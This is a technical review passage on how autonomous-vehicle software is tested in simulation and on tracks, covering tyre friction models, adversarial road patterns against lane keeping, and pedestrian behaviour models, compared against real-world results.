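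Wet roads are modelled with different values of the friction coefficient, μ. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, uses 0.86 for a moderately wet road, while *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) uses 0.6. A car braking from 50 km/h would stop in 11.4 metres at the first value and 16.4 metres at the second. A car that passes a "wet road" test in one simulator may therefore fail it in another.

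### The friction circle and the tyre curve

Braking and steering draw on the same grip. If *F*ₓ is the braking or driving force on a tyre, *F*ᵧ the sideways force and *F*_z the vertical load, then

√(*F*ₓ² + *F*ᵧ²) ≤ μ*F*_z.

Engineers call this limit the friction circle, because the possible combinations of the two forces fill a circle of radius μ*F*_z. A car that takes a bend of 80 metres radius at 50 km/h needs a sideways acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared. At a μ of 0.8, it can still brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, 95 per cent of what it could do on a straight road. At a μ of 0.3, it can brake at only 1.7 metres per second squared, 57 per cent of what it could do on a straight road with the same μ.

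The friction circle gives the maximum force. How much force a tyre actually produces depends on its slip, the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, as a fraction of the car's speed. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel a slip of 1. Many simulators use a curve named after the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka and known as the magic formula, because it fits measurements well without following from the physics of rubber. In its basic form, the braking force at slip κ is

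*F* = *D* sin{*C* arctan[*B*κ − *E*(*B*κ − arctan *B*κ)]}.

*D* is the peak force, μ*F*_z, and *B*, *C* and *E* set the slope and shape of the curve. With typical values for dry asphalt (*B* = 10, *C* = 1.9, *E* = 0.97), the tyre produces 36 per cent of its peak force at a slip of 0.02, 96 per cent at 0.1 and the full amount at just under 0.2. The force then falls as slip increases, to about 91 per cent of the peak when the wheel locks. A locked wheel still brakes the car but can no longer steer it.

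Some simulators replace the curve of tyre force against slip with a straight line. The two give nearly the same force at a slip of 0.02, but at 0.1 the line gives 1.9 times the peak force that the real tyre could produce, so a simulated car with such tyres never skids.

The shape of the curve also makes grip hard to measure from a moving car. A driver can brake gently at 2 metres per second squared equally well whether μ is 0.3 or 0.8. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that a car's sensors reveal the limit clearly only when the tyres come close to it. The slope of the curve at low slip offers a clue, but estimates of it are noisy, and it does not always vary with peak grip. A simulator that makes a road slippery by lowering *D* alone flattens the slope by the same proportion, so it can give the driving software an earlier warning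 of low grip than a real road would.

This difficulty limits how well anyone can estimate the likelihood of a given disturbance. An adversarial test that penalises improbable friction needs data on how often each value occurs on real roads and how long the slippery stretches are. Ojala's method estimates friction along a route after the drive, using only the moments when the tyres slipped a lot. In a simulated test, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for methods that estimate friction during the drive. The test deliberately included hard acceleration, braking and steering, and Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports estimates within 5 to 10 per cent of force-gauge readings for a physical one-tenth-scale car on indoor surfaces.

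### Command errors in place of a slippery road

Many adversaries add errors to the steering and braking commands instead of changing the simulated road. These errors are meant to represent anything that might disturb the car's motion. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a driving policy and an adversary of this kind take turns training against each other, so that the policy learns to cope with the worst errors the adversary can find.

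*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the method to a car keeping or changing lanes on a straight, empty three-lane road, starting at 10 metres per second. The policy could accelerate or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared and steer up to 20 degrees. The adversary could change each command by up to 20 per cent of its maximum, which is 0.6 metres per second squared for acceleration or braking and 4 degrees for steering.

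With the largest error, a car under full braking slows at 2.4 metres per second squared, which is what a road with a μ of about 0.24 would allow. At any other level of braking, the error does not resemble low friction. The table shows a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, first with a constant command error of 20 per cent of that maximum and then on a slippery road.

| Braking requested (m/s²) | No disturbance | Command error of 1.6 m/s² | Slippery road, μ = 0.3 |
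|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 m | 241 m | 48 m |
| 4 | 24 m | 40 m | 33 m |
| 8 | 12 m | 15 m | 33 m |

*Calculated stopping distances from 50 km/h, if the software does not adjust its request.*

The command error severely disrupts gentle braking but barely affects an emergency stop. A slippery road does not affect gentle braking but makes an emergency stop almost three times as long. The same test can therefore produce false alarms in ordinary driving and false confidence in an emergency. In a closed loop, the software would detect that the car was slowing too little and brake harder. Braking harder corrects a command error but does not help on ice once the tyres have reached their limit, so a policy trained against command errors may learn the wrong response.

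Modelling steering and braking errors separately also leaves out the friction circle, the limit on the combined braking and cornering force that tyres can supply. In the 80-metre bend, a driver who brakes too hard on a slippery road loses the ability to steer, even though the steering works. Ma and colleagues' simulated car could not lose grip, because its model of motion contains no tyre forces. Turning the wheels by 20 degrees at 10 metres per second would require a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, about 50% more than a dry road can supply.

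Low grip also lasts for many simulation steps. At 50 km/h, a car takes 1.4 seconds to cross a 20-metre icy patch, or 29 of the 0.05-second steps in this simulation. If the command errors vary independently from step to step, they largely cancel out, and their average over the patch is typically only a fifth as large as a single error. An adversary can keep the error at its maximum throughout, but the error then follows the car everywhere, whereas a patch of ice stays in one place and a car is safer if it slows down before reaching it.

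Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such adversaries do not necessarily capture real disturbances. When they trained the policy directly against the adversary, the adversary almost always chose the largest error allowed, and the policy learned to handle little else. They then rewarded the adversary for staying below the limit and used a training scheme in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour. Together, these changes produced a policy that had no collisions when tested with command errors. They also tested all the policies on altered models of the car, one of which limited how fast the wheels could turn, as on their real test vehicle. Most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than a policy trained without an adversary. The exception was the policy that had avoided all collisions, which was safer and only slightly less efficient. However,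 the altered models could not simulate a loss of grip either, and the experiment did not include a drive in the real car.

### Low-friction tests in simulation

A more faithful test varies the friction along the road. *Online Constraint Optimization* simulates a 2,411-metre track with a short dry section followed by five sections with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. On this track, it compares a controller that estimates friction as it drives with controllers that assume a dry, wet or icy road throughout. An adversary could vary the friction in the same way, choosing where each section begins and how slippery it is.

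*VLM-CASE* (2026) shows grip failing past a threshold in simulation. On dry and wet roads, all the controllers completed every run and kept to their lanes almost equally well. On snow with a μ of 0.2, controllers that did not adjust for the surface finished only a third of their runs. They succeeded at the lowest speed on each route and left the lane in a bend at every higher speed. A controller given information about the snow slowed before the bends and averaged 44 km/h.

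The average distance from the lane centre made the controllers that failed look better than the one that succeeded, at about 0.05 metres compared with 0.20. A failed run ended as soon as the car left its lane, so its average covered only the easy part of the route. An adversary that used this average as its score would avoid the most dangerous roads.

Simulated wet roads can be too mild a test. *SceneFactory* compared two driving policies, one with weather information and one without, on a road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 1.1 and a wet road with a μ of 0.86. Both policies reached their goals in about 78 per cent of cases on either surface. On the wet road, the hardest braking that each car would have needed to avoid a crash averaged 28 metres per second squared for the policy with weather information and 59 for the other. The gap suggests that the first policy drove more cautiously.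 However, tyres on that road can deliver only 8.4, so both averages include many situations in which braking could not have prevented a crash.

Friction can also differ between the wheels of a single car. If the left wheels are on ice and the right ones on asphalt, braking pulls the car to the right. Single-track models, which merge the left and right wheels, cannot reproduce this. *EViDS* (2026) connects CARLA to CarSim, a commercial program for vehicle dynamics, so that each tyre's μ drops from 1.0 to 0.3 when that tyre enters a slippery patch. The car's response agreed with CarSim run on its own. This confirms that the friction values reach the tyres correctly, but it does not test whether CarSim's tyres behave like real ones.

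A friction limit also has to apply to every vehicle on the road. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained an adversary to drive the lead car and provoke a collision, with the friction coefficient μ set between 0.4 and 1.0. They limited the lead car's braking to 6 m/s² to keep collisions avoidable, but at a μ of 0.4, no car can brake harder than 3.9 m/s². Unless the simulator also applies the road's friction limit to the lead car, the adversary can cause a collision by braking harder than is physically possible on that road.

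### Simulated motion compared with real cars

Few researchers have checked simulated braking against a real car. Of the 235 studies surveyed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 37 compared vehicle dynamics or the response to commands, and only four reported a measure of braking. Most of the detailed comparisons come from motor racing, where cars regularly reach the limits of their tyres.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) simulated a lap that a driverless race car had completed at Monza in 2023, at speeds of up to 267 km/h. They replayed the planned path using the car's control software, running the lap 30 times with each of several vehicle models. For each model, they compared the simulated car's largest sideways deviation from the path with the real car's.

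The most detailed model, with a full version of Pacejka's formula, differed from the real car by about 0.1 metres on average. Leaving out the shift of weight between the wheels doubled the difference. Merging the left and right wheels, or changing the tyre model, raised it to between 0.3 and 0.4 metres, an error of more than 40 per cent. All the models except one with 10 per cent less grip tended to predict smaller deviations than the real car's, which suggests they could give false confidence.

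The researchers had fitted the detailed model's tyres to recorded data from the car, which partly explains the model's small error. In further simulated laps at different speeds, a 10 per cent change in grip altered the car's behaviour near its limit more than 18 times as much as any simplification of the model did. In gentle driving, the same change had less effect than any of the simplifications. An ordinary car reaches its limit at low speed on a slippery road, so the right value of μ probably matters more in a test there than a detailed suspension model. That value is hard to determine because grip also depends on the tyres' temperature, load and pressure. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modelling all these effects accurately as infeasible.

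Close agreement on a single figure can hide larger errors. In *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026), the simulated car's best lap took 58.829 seconds and the real car's took 58.763. The simulated engine was less powerful than the real one but delivered its torque too readily, and these two errors nearly cancelled out. They might not do so on a track with different bends and straights. Road shape also matters. *Beyond the Plane* (2026) adds slopes and banking to vehicle models that assume a flat road, and compares the results with data from a full-size race car.

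At lower speed, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compared J-turns in CARLA with J-turns by a full-size Mini Cooper. In a J-turn, a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The real car made two in a parking lot.

| Quantity | Real turn 1 | Real turn 2 | Successful simulated turns (average) |
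|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of turn | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak body roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The simulated car turned by the right amount, but its sideways acceleration was physically impossible, because even at a μ of 0.9, the highest in these tests, it cannot exceed 8.8 metres per second squared. The simulated car was going faster than the real one, which explains part of the difference in acceleration. But harder cornering should also have made its body roll more, and it rolled far less. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. CARLA may therefore be reliable in these conditions for testing whether a car completes a turn, but it is not reliable for testing whether the car skids or rolls over. Two real turns at about 20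 km/h are too few to show how far the agreement on turning extends.

An adversary that could choose the weather and starting time in the simulated tests would also have reported fog and one particular starting time as dangerous, although both results may have come from how the tests were set up. The controller succeeded in 20 per cent of runs in clear weather, 23 per cent in rain with a μ of 0.6 and only 5 per cent in fog with a μ of 0.85. Fog could not have obscured anything, because the controller used no camera and there were no obstacles. But in the foggy runs the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began, which may explain the result. The controller also failed every time it started half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its springs.

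### Worn markings, water and damaged surfaces

Lane markings are the most important part of the road for lane-keeping software. Production systems often switch off or let the car drift out of its lane where markings are faded or inconsistent, according to research summarised in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025). *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews tests on tracks and instrumented roads that link lane detection to rainfall, the contrast between paint and road, and retroreflectivity, the share of the headlights' light that a marking reflects back towards the car.

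Retroreflectivity comes from small glass beads in the paint. Traffic wears them away, and a film of water over them weakens their effect. A simulator can imitate how a worn marking looks in daylight by making the paint more transparent. But a marking that looks new in daylight can almost vanish on a rainy night, and a simulator that treats paint as an ordinary coloured surface will keep it visible.

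Simulated water should change the camera image, the lidar data and the grip together. Deep water can also lift the tyres off the road at motorway speed. CARLA's puddles change only the camera image. Changing only the grip, so that a slippery patch looks dry, is a fair way to model black ice but not a puddle, because a careful car could have detected the water and slowed down.

Potholes also affect both what the camera sees and how the car moves. A dark patch painted on a flat simulated road tests whether the camera detects a pothole, but not what happens when the car drives through one. At 50 km/h, a wheel crosses a half-metre-long hole in 0.036 seconds. A 40-kilogram wheel pushed down by a spring force of 4,000 newtons can drop by up to about 7 centimetres before it hits the far edge. While the wheel is off the ground, it carries no load and so provides no grip for braking or steering.

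Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested how road surfaces mislead lane detection. They used the CARLA simulator to add cracks, shadows, traffic, tyre marks, repairs that resemble lane lines and reflections on wet roads to 94 scenes. On average, these disturbances lowered detectors' accuracy by about 5 per cent and their F1 scores by about 10 per cent. The effect on driving was much larger when OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars, drove through some of the scenes in a closed loop. With road damage, it drifted by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92 per cent of the frames evaluated, and tyre marks led it into a wall.

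Part of this effect may come from CARLA's graphics. Zhang and colleagues took detectors trained on three sets of real images and tested them on the simulated scenes. The detectors' F1 scores were 48 to 58 per cent, and rose by 9 to 15 points after further training on simulated images without any of the disturbances. The simulator's unfamiliar look thus lowered these detectors' scores about as much as cracks and reflections lowered those of other detectors on average. OpenPilot was built for real roads and may have the same weakness.

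The researchers also rebuilt four of the routes on a tabletop and had small robots drive them. A lane detector was 71.1 per cent accurate in simulation and 69.6 per cent accurate on the tabletop. One robot completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain surface and 9 of 40 with printed road damage or shadows from a lamp. A second robot, which used a vision-language model, completed 23 and 4 of 40 respectively. These experiments confirm that a physical pattern seen through a real camera can mislead lane-keeping software. They are poor evidence about full-size cars, since the first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and decided how to steer only twice a second, and the tabletop had no water or worn asphalt.

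### Road patterns designed to mislead lane keeping

An adversary can also design a road pattern instead of choosing from natural ones. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) used optimisation to find patterns that look to a person like dirt or a road repair but make lane-keeping software detect a bend in the lane. It tested OpenPilot in three ways, each with a different part of the system real.

In a full simulation, the car left its lane and hit a barrier or a truck from all 18 starting positions. For the second test, the researchers printed the road and the pattern at one-twelfth of full size and viewed them through OpenPilot's camera. The software computed a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 23.4 degrees to the left in the digital version and 0.9 degrees to the right without the pattern. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was equivalent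 to an overcast midday, so the test did not cover direct sunlight.

In the third test, the researchers drove a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes beside the lane. They fed the false lane detections from the simulation into the car's software rather than putting a pattern on the road. The car hit the boxes in all 10 runs with the false detections and in none of the 10 runs without them. Its automatic emergency braking never activated.

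The Camry test is strong evidence that a real car will follow false lane lines into an obstacle. It does not show that a full-size pattern would keep producing those lines, because the false detections came from a recording and did not change with the car's actual movement. The miniature test used a real camera, but the camera stood still. No experiment tested the whole sequence from a full-size pattern on a road to a moving car's steering.

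Simpler markings misled cars in earlier tests. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes how researchers used a few small stickers to lead a Tesla Model S towards the adjacent lane on a road with no lane lines. Other researchers misled the same model at night by projecting false lines from a drone. However, the effect depends heavily on the surroundings. In the *Dirty Road* tests, short false lines digitally added to recordings of roads with normal markings rarely had any effect.

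Subtler patterns are also harder to reproduce physically. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), printed patterns made detectors report vehicles that were not there. Patterns that resembled road surfaces depended on accurate colours, so they were more sensitive than brightly coloured ones to lighting, printing errors and the reflectivity of the material. The researchers did not test in rain or at night and expected both kinds to perform poorly in those conditions. An attack that fools a detector may still not affect the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent of detections to fail had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans its path.

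## Pedestrians

A pedestrian who notices a car may wait, hurry or step back, so testers have to imitate how a person behaves as well as how a person looks to the sensors. In simulation, a rendered body gives the sensors something to detect, and a motion model determines when that body walks, how fast and in what direction. On a test track, a physical dummy replaces both.

| Stand-in | What it supplies | What it usually leaves out |
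|---|---|---|
| Rendered body | Camera images and sometimes lidar points | Much of the variety in clothing, pose and carried objects; a realistic radar return |
| Motion model | Timing, speed and direction | Eye contact, gestures and groups; often any reaction to the car |
| Track dummy | Real light, laser and radar reflections | Natural gait and changes of pose; any reaction to the car |

Few researchers have studied these differences. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found only 12 that deal with the realism of pedestrians or other vulnerable road users, compared with 50 on the realism of surrounding traffic.

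### The body that the sensors detect

A pedestrian's appearance can affect the path the software predicts for that person. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) recounts that the car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. A simulator cannot reproduce that failure if all its pedestrians walk empty-handed.

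Pathiraja and colleagues used CARLA to vary pedestrians' skin tone, gender and body size in fog and darkness, because nobody can photograph the same people on the same street in every kind of weather. They tested DETR, a detector trained on real photographs, on both real photographs and about 1,000 simulated images per experiment. Skin tone and body size affected how well it detected people, and how much they mattered depended on the mix of people in the scene. In dense fog, it also detected people who were not there, with confidence as high as 0.8.

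Changing one attribute at a time isolates its effect, which a collection of real photographs does not allow. The size of the effect still depends on how CARLA renders skin, cloth and fog. Clothing probably matters more at a distance. At 30 metres, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 52-degree view records a face about 10 pixels wide on a body about 110 pixels tall, so most of the pedestrian's pixels show clothing.

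In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) tested whether software trained only on real people can detect simulated ones. They animated CARLA's pedestrians with recorded human movements and ran a detector on 12,000 of the images. Its average precision was 93.4 per cent, compared with typically over 90 per cent on real photographs. It also located joints about as accurately as in real photographs.

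This is good evidence that the figures are recognisable as people, but weaker evidence that they are as hard to detect as real pedestrians, because the real photographs show different scenes. A second program that outlined the figures must also have failed badly on a minority of images, because its outlines had a median overlap of 0.90 with the correct ones but a mean of only 0.74. An adversary would look for those images. Some may show poses that are difficult in reality too, while others may show a simulator fault, because converting recorded movements to CARLA's skeleton deforms the body in extreme positions.

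Neither check covered lidar or radar. A radar measures how fast each surface approaches or recedes. When a person walks, one foot stands still while the other swings forward at up to about three times walking speed, so the reflection contains a range of speeds. Some radar software uses this pattern to recognise people. A simulated pedestrian that slides along as a rigid shape produces only one speed, as does a dummy with stiff legs.

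### Paths made from random accelerations

In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk test, the adversary sets the acceleration of a pedestrian who starts out walking at 1.4 metres per second. A pedestrian who started 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane collided with the car after an almost undisturbed walk. From 2 metres, the adversary had to bring the pedestrian back towards the car to cause a collision. One search method made the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn sharply into the car, while another found a smoother curve. When two pedestrians approached from opposite sides, one of them again turned towards the car.

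Koren and colleagues blame the car only for the collision that began 4 metres away, which happened because the car did not monitor the kerb. The other two collisions, they write, give a designer no insight into how to improve the car. They propose that the search count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation*, which presents a later version of the method, changes the reward to find failures that are more useful than unavoidable collisions.

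The reward contributes to the problem because the distance term in Koren and colleagues' general formulation favours paths that end near the car, and the penalty meant to counteract this relies on a poor model of walking. The model gives accelerations in the walking direction a spread of 0.1. If that figure is a standard deviation in metres per second squared, and the simulator takes ten steps per second, the random accelerations typically change a pedestrian's speed by only about 0.05 metres per second over three seconds. A real person walking at 1.4 metres per second can stop within 0.7 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. This is 20 standard deviations from the model's mean, or about 6 if the published figure is a variance. The model therefore treats stopping at the kerb, which people often do, as almost impossible.

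The model also leaves out the car's position, so its most likely collision can be very different from the most likely one on a street.

Limiting a simulated pedestrian's acceleration makes the path physically possible, but not necessarily one that a person would plausibly take. With a limit of 1 metre per second squared, as in the reward-augmentation paper, a walking pedestrian needs 1.4 seconds to stop, so the limit rules out an ordinary abrupt stop but still allows a smooth curve into the side of a car. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* considers accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared. Its search selected one that takes the pedestrian into the street just as the car passes the crosswalk, a path that a person could walk by accident but hardly anyone would choose.

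The same search can add an error of up to 2 metres per second to the pedestrian's measured speed. This is faster than walking speed, so a car could perceive someone who is crossing as walking away. A tester can separate the effect of the measurement errors from that of the pedestrian's path by repeating the run without the errors. If the car then stops in time, the failure depends on the measurement errors, and the pedestrian's path may be ordinary.

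### Models that respond to the car

Social-force models make a pedestrian's movement depend on the surroundings. The pedestrian accelerates towards a goal while obstacles and other people push the pedestrian away:

d**v**/d*t* = (*v*₀**e** − **v**)/τ + Σ**f**ᵢ.

Here **v** is the current velocity, *v*₀ the preferred speed, **e** the direction of the goal and τ the time the pedestrian takes to adjust, often about half a second. Each **f**ᵢ is a push from one obstacle, which in the simplest version depends only on distance and weakens as distance grows. A parked car 10 metres away therefore exerts the same push as a car at the same distance approaching at 50 km/h, which will arrive in 0.7 seconds. Real pedestrians consider how soon a car will reach them, so this version can wrongly predict who will step out.

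In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) compared a pedestrian model called COMMOTIONS with CARLA's standard pedestrian. COMMOTIONS simulates imperfect perception, decision-making and movement, with different parameters for each simulated individual. CARLA's pedestrian walks to a destination and avoids nearby obstacles but does not predict what a car will do. In each test, a car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. They ran each combination of pedestrian model, driving software and timing 20 times.

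About 10 per cent of the COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed ahead of the car when it was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did when it was 18 seconds away. Studies of real pedestrians have found the same kind of increase. CARLA's pedestrian showed no clear trend and had several collisions, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrians had none. The comparison is slightly imperfect because CARLA could place its own pedestrian only at the predefined point nearest the intended starting position.

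In the crossing at the start of this report, the pedestrian also starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane, but the car is only 3 seconds away. Most of the COMMOTIONS pedestrians would clearly refuse such a short gap, even allowing for the time they lose by starting from a standstill. A test with that crossing is still useful for examining how a car copes with a careless pedestrian, because some people do step out without looking, but it shows little about everyday crossings.

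The researchers then let an adversary control only who crossed and when. COMMOTIONS determined how the person moved, so the adversary could not make anyone swerve into the car. For each of 100 simulated individuals, the adversary searched for the crossing time that left the shortest interval between either the pedestrian or the car leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. For eight individuals, the interval fell below 1.5 seconds, the study's limit for a safe encounter, but only in some runs.

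Wang, Dogar and colleagues also used these dangerous encounters to tune the distance at which CARLA's driving software starts an emergency stop. They also tuned it separately on random COMMOTIONS encounters and on an adversarial jaywalker, a social-force pedestrian that can dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. They then tested every setting on the most dangerous timing for each of the 100 individuals.

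| Pedestrians used for tuning | Smallest gap | Average gap | Runs with abrupt braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 s | 2.48 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| COMMOTIONS, dangerous encounters | 1.80 s | 4.96 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| COMMOTIONS, random encounters | 1.23 s | 5.32 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial jaywalker | 1.62 s | 5.52 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

*Abrupt braking means a deceleration of more than 2.5 metres per second squared.*

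The researchers conclude that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour made the car overcautious. The table supports this only in part. Tuning on the jaywalker also removed every gap below 1.5 seconds, and each encounter took only a fifth of a second longer than with tuning on dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters. The test favoured the COMMOTIONS settings because all the test pedestrians came from that model. The jaywalker setting might do better with a real person who freezes in the road.

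*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that learns to cross by trial and error. The simulated pedestrian estimates distances imperfectly, watches at most two approaching vehicles per lane, decides what to do every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to act on each decision. It can stop, walk, run or step back. The researchers looked for ten behaviours known from studies of real people, such as hesitating more in dense traffic and accepting a shorter gap after a long wait, and the model showed all ten. For most of them, the researchers compared only the direction of the effect with human data, so the sizes of those effects could still be wrong.

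Vehicles hit the learned pedestrian in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 simulated crossings and CARLA's standard pedestrian in 23.3 per cent of 2,000. Wang, Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that even the lower figure exceeds real rates. At that rate, a person who crossed two roads a day would be hit about once a week. The rates are high partly because the simulated drivers do not give way to pedestrians.

The rewards used in training may be another reason. The pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side and another 5 for progress on the way, and loses 120 for being hit. If *p* is the probability of a collision, the expected reward for crossing is roughly 45(1 − *p*) − 120*p*, leaving out smaller terms such as the time penalty. This is positive when *p* is below about 27 per cent. A pedestrian with one last chance to cross would therefore have a higher expected reward from accepting a one-in-four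 risk of being hit than from staying on the kerb. An adversary that used this model could find many collisions that result from these rewards rather than from human behaviour.

COMMOTIONS does not model eye contact, groups of pedestrians or cultural norms. The learned model covers only single pedestrians at crosswalks and does not account for traffic lights. Neither model can be used to test whether a car responds properly to a pedestrian who waves it through.

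### Real movements without real decisions

A tester can also replay the movements of real people. Ramesh and colleagues began with about 30,000 recorded movements, mostly from motion-capture studies of everyday activities, and kept 4,730 that could occur in traffic. They added these movements to CARLA on 110 routes and tested three driving systems that have few or no collisions on CARLA's standard benchmark.

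| Driving system | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 |
| TransFuser | 7.43 |

No real street has several pedestrian collisions per kilometre. The limb movements come from recordings of real people, but those people were not looking at a car. In the simulation, a pedestrian starts to move when the test car comes near or another trigger fires. The software steers pedestrians around walls and parked cars but lets them walk into moving ones, where a real person would often have stopped. Ramesh and colleagues report no run in which CARLA's standard pedestrians started from the same places at the same times, so the results do not show how much of the increase comes from realistic movement and how much from the number and timing of the crossings.

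Two further tests of InterFuser are more informative. When every pedestrian crossed from the left, InterFuser had 8.35 collisions per kilometre and often predicted they would walk the opposite way. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most pedestrians came from the right. People do cross from the left, so this is a plausible fault in the software, even though the collision rate is unrealistic.

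When every simulated pedestrian stood still, InterFuser had only 0.16 collisions per kilometre, but 64 per cent of its braking events counted as unnecessary. In one case it waited 12 seconds for a pedestrian who showed no sign of crossing. The 64 per cent overstates how often InterFuser braked without good reason, because slowing down near a person on the kerb can be sensible. A real pedestrian might also have ended the wait by looking away or waving the car on, but the simulated pedestrians cannot respond to a car in these ways.

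### The GoMentum experiment

A track test with a dummy uses the real car, sensors and brakes. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is an early and still unusually complete comparison of such tests with simulation. The researchers chose test cases in simulation and repeated them at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, with a car running Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In the scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross the car's path and may hesitate.

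The researchers simulated 1,294 variations, of which about 2 per cent (roughly 26) broke the safety rule. They selected two cases that had been unsafe in simulation and five that had been safe or marginal, and ran these seven on the track 23 times in total with a dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Same result on the track | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (63%) | 24–91% |
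| Safe or marginal | 5 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 68–99.8% |

*Exact binomial intervals, which assume that the runs are independent.*

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. Fremont and colleagues conclude that simulation can efficiently identify real failures. The result supports this, since eight track runs exposed five failures of a car that had passed almost all of its simulated tests.

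The intervals are wide, and they understate the true uncertainty because repeated runs of one case share the same geometry and much of the same timing. Eight runs of two cases therefore provide less information than runs of eight different cases would. There were only seven cases in all. At best, both of the cases that were unsafe in simulation failed at least once on the track, along with one of the other five. If three of the seven cases were bound to fail, two cases picked at random would both be among those three one time in seven.

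The seven cases also came from selected regions of the simulated results, so the percentages do not apply to all 1,294 variations. If they did, about 16 of the 26 unsafe cases (five eighths) would fail in reality, as would about 85 of the 1,268 others (one fifteenth). Most real failures would then be among the cases that had passed in simulation. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately included marginal cases, but 14 safe runs out of 15 still leave room for many real failures among so many cases.

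The dummy used in the track runs could not step back from the car inching towards it, as a person might have. The collision is strong evidence of how the car behaves towards a hesitant figure, but weaker evidence that it would have hit a hesitant person.

### Where the simulated and real runs diverged

Simulated and track runs can have the same result but still differ widely. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in the first track run. In another case, the smallest distance varied from 3 to 14 metres across track runs, so no single simulated value could have matched them all.

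Some of this variation probably arose because a person triggered the dummy by hand, whereas a simulator starts its pedestrian at exactly the same moment every time. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and the dummy starts half a second late, the car is 2.5 metres further along when the dummy reaches any given point. The car's response can then enlarge the difference, because the car may drive through ahead of a slightly later dummy instead of waiting for it.

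Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated track runs and compared the simulated paths with the real ones. They used the Skorokhod metric, which allows one run to be ahead of the other but counts the time difference as part of the error. Let *x*(*t*) be the position in the real run at time *t* and *y*(*t*) the position in the simulated run. A function *r* matches each moment *t* of the real run with a moment *r*(*t*) of the simulated one, always in the same order. The metric is

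*D*(*x*, *y*) = min over *r* of max{ max |*r*(*t*) − *t*|, max ‖*x*(*t*) − *y*(*r*(*t*))‖ },

where the two inner maxima run over all times *t*. The first is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest distance that remains between the paths after the shift. The metric takes the larger of these and chooses *r* to make it as small as possible.

Suppose a simulated car follows the same path as the real one at 10 metres per second, but 2 seconds later. Comparing their positions at equal times gives an error of 20 metres. The Skorokhod distance is at most 2, because a shift of 2 seconds makes the paths coincide. This distance combines seconds and metres, which requires a choice of scale, and here one second counts as much as one metre.

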